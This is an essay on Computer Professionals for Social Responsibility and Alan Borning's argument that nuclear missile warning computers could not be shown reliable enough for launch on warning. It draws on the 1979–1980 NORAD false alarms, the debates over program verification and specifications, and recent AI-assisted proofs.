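# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility on Computer Reliability and Launch on Warning

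## The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the computer scientists who responded

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American association of computer scientists that began in 1981, incorporated in 1983 and dissolved in 2013. In the 1980s its members argued that nobody could trust the computers in the missile warning system enough to fire nuclear weapons on their evidence. Launch on warning is the policy of firing missiles in retaliation when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the case most fully in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He reviewed the warning system's known failures, asked whether anyone could establish that such a system was reliable, and considered what the answer meant for launch on warning. He began with the false alarms of June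 1980 and November 1979.

### How a warning reached the commanders

US Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the June alarms at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described a warning chain that started with satellites, which picked up the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through. A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves less time. Because the satellites and radars respond to different physical effects, each can check the other, a principle the military calls dual phenomenology.

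Four command posts watched for an attack. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command, ran the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. The remaining sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it by computer and sent the results to the other three. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon therefore received information about a submarine missile attack both directly from the sensors and from NORAD.

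When something suspicious appeared, the officers on duty at the four posts joined a Missile Display Conference to judge it. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive an attack. The last level, the Missile Attack Conference, would have brought in the president, but it had never been called.

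Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences, the lowest level, in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, for a total of 3,703 in eighteen months. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. The senators traced all 3,703 routine conferences to something a sensor had really picked up or to a change in the sensors' position or settings, rather than to computer failures. Various things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared signals like a missile's, and making the satellites less sensitive would risk missing a launch. NORAD had kept no record of computer and communications faults before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

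Critics did not always distinguish computer errors from ambiguities. Schaefer's *'Launch On Warning'* (1981), an early article against the policy in the magazine *Science for the People*, described "computer errors and ambiguities" as countless and routine. The ambiguities were routine, but the only indication of how common the errors were was a guess by NORAD.

Four events in those eighteen months escalated to a Threat Assessment Conference. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and the path of one appeared unusual. No object in the sky caused the other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980.

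### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, to 200 according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a secret memorandum that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown sent to President Jimmy Carter four days afterwards. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, and within two minutes the crews were on their way to their aircraft with orders to start the engines. Borning put the number of B-52 crews at about 100. The order was a precaution to give the bombers a chance of escaping missiles aimed at their bases.

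SAC's screens then cleared. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, passed to the Pentagon, SAC's commander told the crews to shut down their engines but stay aboard. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a Missile Display Conference. Shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed.

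By then the officers doubted that an attack was under way, and Hart and Goldwater listed their good reasons: the sensors reported nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. The senators explained that this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

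Borning wrote that the alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds. A contemporary news report, NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, also gave three minutes. Brown's memorandum gives a much longer timeline: the threat conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. NORAD's own chronology, published as the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, shows the same 32 minutes. The short figure is probably the time officers took to recognise the error. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had done so "within 2-3 minutes". Borning worked mainly from the senators' unclassified report and could not have known the longer figure from Brown's secret memorandum. That figure makes the episode look worse than Borning's account does, because officers who doubted the attack almost at once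 still took longer than the flight time of an ICBM to end the conference and the alert.

NORAD left its computers in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur, and it did on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the alternate post's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start engines, although a program installed after the first alarm was supposed to catch the fault. This time the officers did not escalate to a Threat Assessment Conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. Brown's memorandum also disclosed that on 28 May false missiles had appeared for six seconds at SAC and the alternate post, and that nobody had taken alert action.

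### The fault in the messages

Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a small computer at NORAD called a communications multiplexer. The multiplexer put results from NORAD's main computers into messages for the other command posts, without analyzing them. It sent messages constantly to show that the lines were open, using filler when there was nothing to report. The filler had the same form as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different places and for different command posts, so the test messages showed 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

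Borning pointed out that the messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting errors. To use such a code, the sending machine calculates it from the contents of the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. NORAD's staff could not see the error either, because their screens received data by another route and they had no display of what the multiplexer was sending to everyone else.

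Borning called this "a hardware failure coupled with bad design", and the bad design deserves more weight. Engineers expect chips to fail and plan for it, but this design allowed a single failed chip to trigger a warning of nuclear attack. Most of the repairs concerned the design, which supports his description. NORAD changed the filler so that it no longer had a field for the number of missiles, added error checks and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the crews.

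Some doubt about the chip remained. Brown reported to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The 2s account for most of the numbers on the screens, but they don't obviously explain the six missiles shown at the Pentagon on 6 June or the 9,000 shown on the alternate post's display on 28 May.

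### November 1979

The earlier alarm looked far more like a real attack. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's own display showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, and ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The aircraft from which the president would command in a nuclear war also took off, but he was not on board. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

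Borning attributed the alarm to human error, writing that someone had fed a test tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer that was wrongly connected to the live warning system. Newspapers had reported much the same, based on Pentagon briefings. The official accounts are more cautious. Hart and Goldwater wrote only of the "inadvertent introduction of simulated data" and did not mention a tape. Congress's auditors, the GAO, likewise referred in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) to test data that had accidentally entered the operational system.

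In a secret explanation to Carter, which survives in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown blamed a "test attack scenario" that entered the live display. He added that NORAD would no longer connect its test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. After four months of investigation, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both".

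The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary by a research institute in Washington, rejects the wrong-tape story as a distortion. According to the collection, software that was testing NORAD's new computers somehow sent a simulated attack to the regular display. After months of tests, the people who ran the system could not say how this had happened. A tape may still have been involved, since a State Department cable in the collection mentions the transmission of part of one. The records point to a funding decision rather than a careless operator. NORAD officials told Hart that they had seen the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for a separate computer, but were turned down for lack of funds. Borning used the November false alarm as his example of operator error, alongside the hardware error of June,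 but the declassified evidence makes it a less clear example.

Accounts also differ on how far the forces reacted. Schaefer wrote that all ICBM bases went on a low-level alert in which crews took out their launch keys. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any American nuclear force. Brown's account is the better evidence. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but in the same memorandum he admitted mistakes involving the fighters and the command aircraft.

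Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon ended the alarm by checking the satellites and radars, which were running normally and showed no missiles. Brown concluded that the system was "fundamentally sound". The same checks worked again seven months later, in June, but Brown then wrote to Carter that the June failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

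Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff who later became Secretary of Defense, told the best-known story about these alarms in his 1996 memoirs. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report roughly 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

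Gates blamed the false alarm on exercise tapes, which points to November 1979 as the date of the call, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, dated the call to 3 June 1980. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, gave the same date after a revision that took account of newly declassified documents, but still blamed exercise tapes.

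The June alarm fits Gates's story better than the November one. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, whereas the November alarm was over in six minutes. The June displays also jumped from about 200 missiles to about 2,000, much as in Gates's story. A later collection from the National Security Archive quotes Odom as saying of the June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another alarm, on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon rang him at four in the morning about a missile off the coast of Oregon. That alarm involved a single missile, so it cannot be the one Gates described, but memories of several alarms may have been combined. Gates had the story second-hand and published it sixteen years later. June 1980 is the probable date, and Brzezinski's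 recollection is the only source for the detail about the last minute before the call to Carter.

Hart and Goldwater denied outright that the United States had nearly fired its missiles, and Borning agreed that the country had been "nowhere near" doing so. People had noticed the computers' errors in the time that the procedures gave them. But the senators wrote that more false alerts would come, and they wondered whether officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first and confused them.

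### The beginnings of CPSR

CPSR's founders were responding to a wider fear of nuclear war as well as to the false alarms. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history based on archives and interviews with early members, traces the group to an internal mailing list started in 1981 by Severo Ornstein and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. PARC attracted people who wanted to do computer research without applying for military money. Researchers and graduate students from nearby Stanford University joined the discussions, and the group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. It registered as a non-profit organisation early in 1983, opened an office and began a newsletter.

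The founders modeled their organization on Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had shown that a profession could oppose nuclear war by speaking about what it knew. In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, circulated a general statement that expressed particular alarm at "the increasing role that computers play in the threat of nuclear war". Lucy Suchman, a co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, often led the discussions in which members debated whether to object to military computing on moral and political grounds or only on technical ones. In public they kept mostly to technical arguments, and the false alarms were useful because they were documented failures that a computer scientist could explain with some authority.

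Borning's work began separately, in a seminar at the University of Washington in the autumn of 1982. He presented parts of an early version to the fourth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which printed them in October 1984. The full article came out in February 1987 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists. CPSR members helped him with the article, but it is not an official CPSR statement.

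## Why no one could show that the warning system was reliable

Borning asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume computer systems like the warning system will work without failure. He thought not. He did not try to prove that failures will occur in complex military systems, only that there is "considerable doubt that adequate reliability can be achieved". Adequate reliability meant a higher standard than for any other computer system, because a failure could help to start a nuclear war.

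This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on the system. Borning only had to show that the usual ways of establishing reliability fall short in this case, not find the next fault. He had four reasons for thinking they do. First, complex systems encounter events that their designers did not foresee. Second, a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification (the statement of what the system should do in each circumstance), but not that the specification is right. Third, engineers come to trust a complex system by using it under real conditions, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear crisis. Fourth, the spare equipment and repairs meant to make a system more reliable introduce faults of their own.

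### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960 the warning system at NORAD indicated a massive Soviet missile attack, with a certainty of 99.9 percent. The alarm came from a radar at Thule in Greenland, which had picked up echoes from the rising moon. Borning said this happened because nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, began *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a physicians' congress on nuclear war, with the same alarm. He credited common sense with stopping it, noting that the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an undated article Thompson wrote with the British group Computing and Social Responsibility, it took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the warning was false.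 Smith's main source was a book on computers that relied on newspaper stories from December 1960, so the details are less certain than those of the 1980 alarms, for which official records survive.

In June 1980 a chip broke, and a standard error check would have caught the garbled messages. Such a check is possible because a designer can specify in advance that a correct message is the one the sender sent. In the 1960 episode, no part had broken and the radar was receiving real echoes from the moon. By Smith's account, the program worked as specified. Checking it against its specification would have found no error, because the specification left out the moon.

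Smith argued that the list of things designers must remember has no end, so even a more careful team, which might well have remembered the moon, could not have covered everything. He imagined a contract for a refrigerator in which the buyer specifies the temperature, power consumption, price and volume, but does not think to add that the refrigerator must not fling out projectiles when someone opens the door. Nor does the contract cover a customer who puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which the computers of 1985 did not have.

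### What a proof of correctness proves

In the 1980s the most ambitious answer to software errors was program verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Smith said the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it over ten years. Proving the warning programs correct might seem to remove the doubts about them.

Smith used a small example to show that a program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what the programmer wanted. A programmer wants to split a number into two factors. She specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She then writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to rule out 1. If she rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14, which also satisfy the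 new specification.

The specification and the program are both formal descriptions, and a proof shows that they agree with each other. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness, and he proposed "relative consistency" instead. Both descriptions rest on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the system deals with. A model of air traffic, for example, has to leave out the pilots' taste in music and nearly everything else to be usable. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to its model, but Smith pointed out that nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. The 1960 alarm arose from a mismatch between the model and the world.

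He still saw value in verification. Writing a specification and attempting a proof forces programmers to set out their assumptions, and they often find mistakes as they do so. Borning agreed, and expected better methods to reduce the errors made in turning a specification into a program, but he said the "hardest and most intractable problem" was deciding what the system should do.

### How long a test would take

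Borning acknowledged that routine operation would quickly expose a problem like the one the moon caused, as it did. But the warning system also has to work during periods of international tension and high alert. To test it fully, the superpowers would have to go through many such periods, which Borning called "clearly an unacceptably dangerous proposition". Simulated attacks are a poor substitute, since designers can simulate only what they have thought of. In Smith's terms, a simulation tests the program against the model but doesn't test the model itself.

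Even in peacetime the evidence builds up slowly. Borning noted that statistical testing takes prohibitively long when the errors in question are rare, and a simple illustration, which is not his, gives the scale. Suppose that serious false alarms occur at random, at an average rate of one per century. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−T/100). To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than one per century, an observer needs an alarm-free run long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

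T = 100 × ln 20 ≈ 300 years

A single alarm during the trial would raise its required length to about 474 years. Twenty years without an alarm would rule out only alarm rates higher than about one every seven years.

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial, but NORAD was planning to replace its main computers, a 1960s design, in 1988. Running many copies side by side would not shorten the trial much, because they would all be monitoring the same sky. Even three centuries of peacetime operation would provide evidence only about how the system performs in peacetime.

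### Faults from safeguards and repairs

Besides running long trials, engineers duplicate equipment so that one part can fail without stopping the whole system, and they estimate the small chance that all the copies fail together. Borning accepted that duplication works well against broken components, but he worried that it makes the system more complicated. His main example was the first space shuttle.

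Four of the shuttle's five computers ran identical software, so that they could outvote one that went wrong. The fifth ran a backup program written by a different company, in case a software error disabled the other four at once. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the backup could not synchronise with the main computers, so NASA postponed the flight.

John Garman, a manager in NASA's spacecraft software division, later explained what had happened in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981). The first computer to be switched on had to calculate a start time for its regular tasks. It should have used the current time from its clock, but it read the clock only if its queue of scheduled events was empty. About two years before the flight, programmers made a change that left an entry in the queue, so the computer used that entry's time as the current time. This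 did no harm until a year later, when they slightly lengthened a delay to fix an unrelated overload. The longer delay created a 1 in 67 chance that the computer would treat its start time as already past and run nearly all its tasks one cycle late. A few tasks stayed on schedule, so they appeared early to the backup, which ignored data that arrived at unexpected times.

Restarting the computers cleared the fault, and the shuttle flew two days later. Garman was sure the fault would not have endangered the flight. But the fault had come from two measures meant to improve reliability, a backup system and a repair. It had apparently shown up in a laboratory four months earlier, but no one recognised it. People on the project were still arguing about whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable. Borning also cited an estimate that a fix has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing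 a new error.

The ARPANET, a computer network funded by the US government, also shows that long use does not prove a system reliable. Its designers intended that no single hardware fault could bring down the whole network. But in October 1980, after several years of operation, an unusual hardware fault sent a high-priority process out of control. The process consumed the resources that other processes needed, and the entire network went down.

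Borning also cited a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which started in one cable tray and disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Estimates of tiny failure rates usually assume that safeguards fail independently, and at Browns Ferry they did not. This part of his argument is the least relevant to the warning system, because Borning himself thought its two kinds of sensor, satellites and radars, were very unlikely to both give a false alarm at the same time in normal circumstances.

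### The objections of 1985

In August 1985 John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of artificial intelligence research, challenged computer scientists who were making similar arguments against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's planned missile shield. Neumann (1985) reprinted his messages and the replies in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an email digest. Some critics had said that nobody could write and verify the SDI software without a series of nuclear wars for practice. McCarthy answered that no accepted principle of computer science shows that people cannot write and debug a particular program if it is mathematically possible. He said that new techniques combining simulation and proof might succeed. He took no position on whether SDI was feasible and admitted that he did not know the literature on software engineering. But he suspected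 the critics of exaggerating their authority to help a cause they supported for other reasons.

David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from the panel advising the Pentagon on SDI's computing, replied that McCarthy was attacking a claim he had never made. His own claim was the "much weaker and safer" one that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged". His reasons were that nobody can be sure the specification is right, and that any exact mathematical description of what a large program does is enormous. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. Software's behaviour does not change smoothly, so a program's success in one test is little evidence of how it will handle the next case.

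Peter Karp defended what he called "CPSR's approach" differently. He granted that theory does not rule out proofs of such complex programs, and noted that McCarthy conceded that theory could not yet supply them. People therefore had to judge how likely present methods were to produce software reliable enough for the risks involved. Those who have spent their careers debugging large programs are among the best placed to make that judgement.

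McCarthy's objection applies to some of the critics. Thompson's article made a claim that no theorem supports when it declared reliable automatic launch on warning impossible: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." The objection does not apply to Borning's article, which claims only that there is considerable doubt. Expert judgement of Karp's kind can support such a doubt, even though it cannot settle the matter.

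The exchange concerned SDI software, which did not yet exist and which, by the estimates Borning cited, would run to between 6 and 10 million lines. The warning system was simpler, and parts of it had been in use for decades. Every routine conference about an ambiguous signal was a small test under real conditions. The objection that nobody could test the system is therefore weaker for the warning system in peacetime than for SDI. But Parnas's point about specifications applies fully to the warning system, and so does the problem of testing how it would behave in a crisis.

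Martin Moore, a software analyst for the defence contractor RCA, had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. He said that nobody could test it fully without blowing up a missile. If it failed to act, thousands might die, and if it acted wrongly, it might destroy a space shuttle. Moore nevertheless judged the risk acceptably low, and he pointed out that the existing missile warning system could not be fully tested either. He expected that some system, perhaps one for launch on warning, would sooner or later have life-and-death authority over the whole planet, so he thought good engineers should work on making such systems reliable instead of calling them impossible.

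Moore was right that society accepts systems that nobody can fully test. But how much doubt is tolerable depends on how bad a failure would be, and even Moore could agree with those who thought any risk too great for SDI. His example of the warning system also supports Borning's side. People could tolerate its false alarms because officers checked them. Thompson generalised this, saying that organisations use complex systems of this kind for advice, which a person then reviews.

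Some of Borning's evidence counts against the Pentagon's engineering more than against engineering in general. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 percent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command and control computers succeeded. Borning agreed that up-to-date hardware and software methods would bring substantial improvements.

### Program verification since 1987

When Borning wrote, researchers had proved simple compilers correct, but he considered it "well beyond the state of the art" to do the same for programs as complex as those that analysed satellite data in real time. In 1985, Smith put the limit for such proofs at programs of several hundred lines.

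That limit no longer holds. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, given a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, the tested parts of the libraries will not crash, misuse memory or violate their built-in checks on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and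 fixed hundreds of bugs.

Borning's practical objection, that nobody could carry out proofs on programs of realistic size, has therefore lost most of its force. His point about repairs is also weaker, since programmers can easily prove a program again after every change. If someone had thought to specify that the shuttle's backup must always synchronise, an attempt to prove it would have failed with the longer delay in place.

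The objection about specifications still stands. The 1960 warning program did not crash, so it could have passed all the new no-crash proofs and still reported the moon as a missile attack. OpenNET also describes a more demanding proof, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. People invented that format and could write down all its rules, but nobody can list everything that might look like a missile to a radar or an infrared sensor.

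People who work in verification say much the same about its recent success. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, wrote that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, reminded enthusiasts that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Writing the assumptions down still exposes some mistakes in them, as it did in Smith's day, and AI makes it practical to do this far more often.

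### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, has worked on the safety of complex systems for some forty years. Her paper for the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), argued that traditional safety analysis looks for components that might fail, while many modern accidents happen when every component meets its requirements. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief, expected signal. The software followed its requirements by interpreting the signal as a landing, and it shut off the engines too early.

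Leveson's method starts from the outcome to be avoided and works backwards through the commands that could produce it. Analysts applied it to the American missile defence system shortly before deployment, looking for ways the system might launch an interceptor by mistake. In one scenario of the type they found, every part works as designed, but a test command reaches a live launcher in the short interval before the control computer registers that the simulator is disconnected. The scenario closely resembles the false alarm of November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live display, and it suggests that a systematic search can find at least some of the events that designers overlook. Leveson did not think it could find them all. She wrote that engineers now build systems whose harmful behaviour they cannot fully anticipate before use.

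She was more hopeful than Borning about what discipline can achieve. She praised the shuttle's software for its very low rate of errors in flight, which she credited to careful requirements, thorough testing and NASA's close control of the work. For nuclear command and control, she recommended simpler designs, less software and no AI, because no one could yet show that AI was trustworthy enough.

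Leveson argued that false alarms had never led to a nuclear disaster mostly because conservative engineering kept software out of critical functions. Her best evidence concerns the warheads, where simple mechanical safeguards have prevented accidental detonation even in crashes. Her explanation fits the warning system less well, because the message design behind the false alarms of June 1980 was hardly conservative.

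## Why launch on warning makes computer errors more dangerous

An unreliable warning system does little harm as long as people have time to check its reports. Borning objected to launch on warning because it removes most of that time. He placed retaliation policies on a scale of how long a country waits before firing. Under launch on warning, a country fires before any enemy warhead has exploded. Under launch on impact, it waits for evidence of at least one nuclear explosion. A country that rides out the attack absorbs the strike and retaliates only after confirming that it took place.

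"Launch under attack" has no fixed meaning. Some authors use it to mean launch on warning, while others require stronger evidence, such as data from a second kind of sensor or reports of explosions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning, according to a National Security Archive collection of declassified records (2019). But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of the policy, told the Archive that commanders with authority delegated in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack, and that SAC called this delayed response launch under attack.

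### Why planners wanted it

A missile silo cannot move, so its safety depends on thick concrete and on the inaccuracy of enemy missiles. By the 1980s missiles had become more accurate. Borning cited an accuracy of 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II missile and 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III, meaning that half the warheads should land within that distance of the target. Soviet missiles had improved similarly. Planners feared that a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles, and launch on warning would avoid this by launching them before the attacking warheads reached their silos.

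Launch on warning was also cheap. The Pentagon had planned to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them, and the Reagan administration chose to put MX missiles in existing silos. In May 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey told senators that these missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". They would not say whether the country was moving towards launch under attack.

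The fear was exaggerated. Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (2024) that a Soviet warhead had to land within about 1,000 feet of an American silo to destroy it. The papers of a senior Soviet official later revealed that in 1991 Soviet ICBMs were still not accurate enough to carry out the feared attack. American submarines at sea could have retaliated in any case.

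The Soviet Union had more reason to worry because it kept a larger share of its warheads on land. NATO's Pershing II missiles in Western Europe could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less, although experts disagreed about whether they could reach the command centres around Moscow. Soviet spokesmen threatened to respond with launch on warning, but in March 1983 the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied that the country was adopting it.

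### The minutes available

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and ground radars can confirm a satellite's warning about halfway through. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If commanders wait for both kinds of sensor, a rough calculation gives them

30 − 15 − 7 = 8 minutes

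to assess the warning, reach the president and get a decision. In a later exchange, von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, put the president's time at less than 10 minutes.

Missiles launched from submarines leave even less time to respond. A 1981 Pentagon study considered an attack in which the first missiles struck the command system 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. Launch on warning could therefore fail in a real attack and still carry the risk of a mistaken launch.

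Borning argued that the errors of 1979 and 1980 did no lasting harm because the procedures gave people enough time to notice them. But officers recognised the June 1980 error within about three minutes, and the whole alert of November 1979 lasted about six. Both times fit within the eight minutes above, so these alarms do not show that launch on warning would have led to war. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, pointed out that the world was also calm when the implausible numbers of June 1980 appeared. He thought that a less obvious malfunction at a tenser time could be more troublesome.

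Crews may not always get the time they need. Blair, whom von Hippel quoted, said that warning crews took eight minutes to cancel each of the two false alarms he considered scariest. The launch-on-warning procedure allowed them three minutes, and they were "fired on the spot". If Blair was right, the crews were punished for the caution that Borning was counting on.

Launch on warning also makes mistakes harder to reverse. SAC could have recalled its bombers if they had taken off in June 1980, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. National Security Council analysts raised this objection around 1960, when they questioned whether the country should ever fire such missiles solely on information from a warning system. Missiles on test flights carry explosive charges so that controllers can destroy them if they go off course. Von Hippel noted that armed missiles have no such charges because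 planners feared that an enemy might learn the destruct code.

### Errors in a crisis

Borning expected that a country adopting launch on warning would almost certainly switch it on only in a crisis. He saw this as an admission that the warning system was not fully reliable, and it meant the country would rely on that system "at precisely the moment when the greatest caution was required".

Computer errors are harder to dismiss in a crisis. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system has a one in a thousand chance of producing a convincing false alarm on any given day. In quiet times, an officer might put the chance of a Soviet attack that day at one in a million, so a convincing alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. In a crisis, the same officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a hundred, so the same alarm is about ten times more likely to be real than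 false. The officer reasons correctly in both cases, even though the system's false alarm rate has not changed.

The other side's reactions add to the danger. Soviet observers could have seen some of the American precautions of June 1980. If Moscow had raised its own readiness in response, American officers would have had real evidence of Soviet preparations alongside the false missiles on their screens. Borning therefore described the two countries' forces as a single interacting system, which became more tightly coupled as each side went on alert. He cited as a precedent the summer of 1914, when mobilisation by some European powers led others to mobilise.

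Pentagon officials said they saw no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980. But when a reporter asked Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross about the danger of escalating alerts, he answered, "I'm going to duck that question."

Unrelated events can also look like parts of one plan. Borning took an example from Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American military headquarters in Europe received a report of unidentified jets flying over Turkey. There were also reports of 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Russian fleet passing through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

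The jets reported over Turkey were actually a flock of swans. The fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Computers caused none of these mistakes, so the episode is evidence about how people interpret warnings in a crisis, not about how reliable computers are. It also happened before ICBMs were in service, when a nuclear attack would have come by bomber and commanders had hours to make sense of such reports.

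Borning conceded that an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk" of nuclear war. He thought the greater risk came from a crisis combined with mutually reinforcing alerts and a machine or human failure. This claim is more careful than the idea that a faulty chip could start a war, but it is harder to test, because a long peacetime record of harmless false alarms cannot refute it and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 do little to confirm it.

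### The case for keeping the option

General Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that the United States had the option to launch on warning and must keep it. An enemy could never be sure that the Americans wouldn't use it, so he would always have to plan for it. In 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials had similarly preferred to leave Moscow uncertain. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* makes much the same case today, that uncertainty about the American response deters a first strike.

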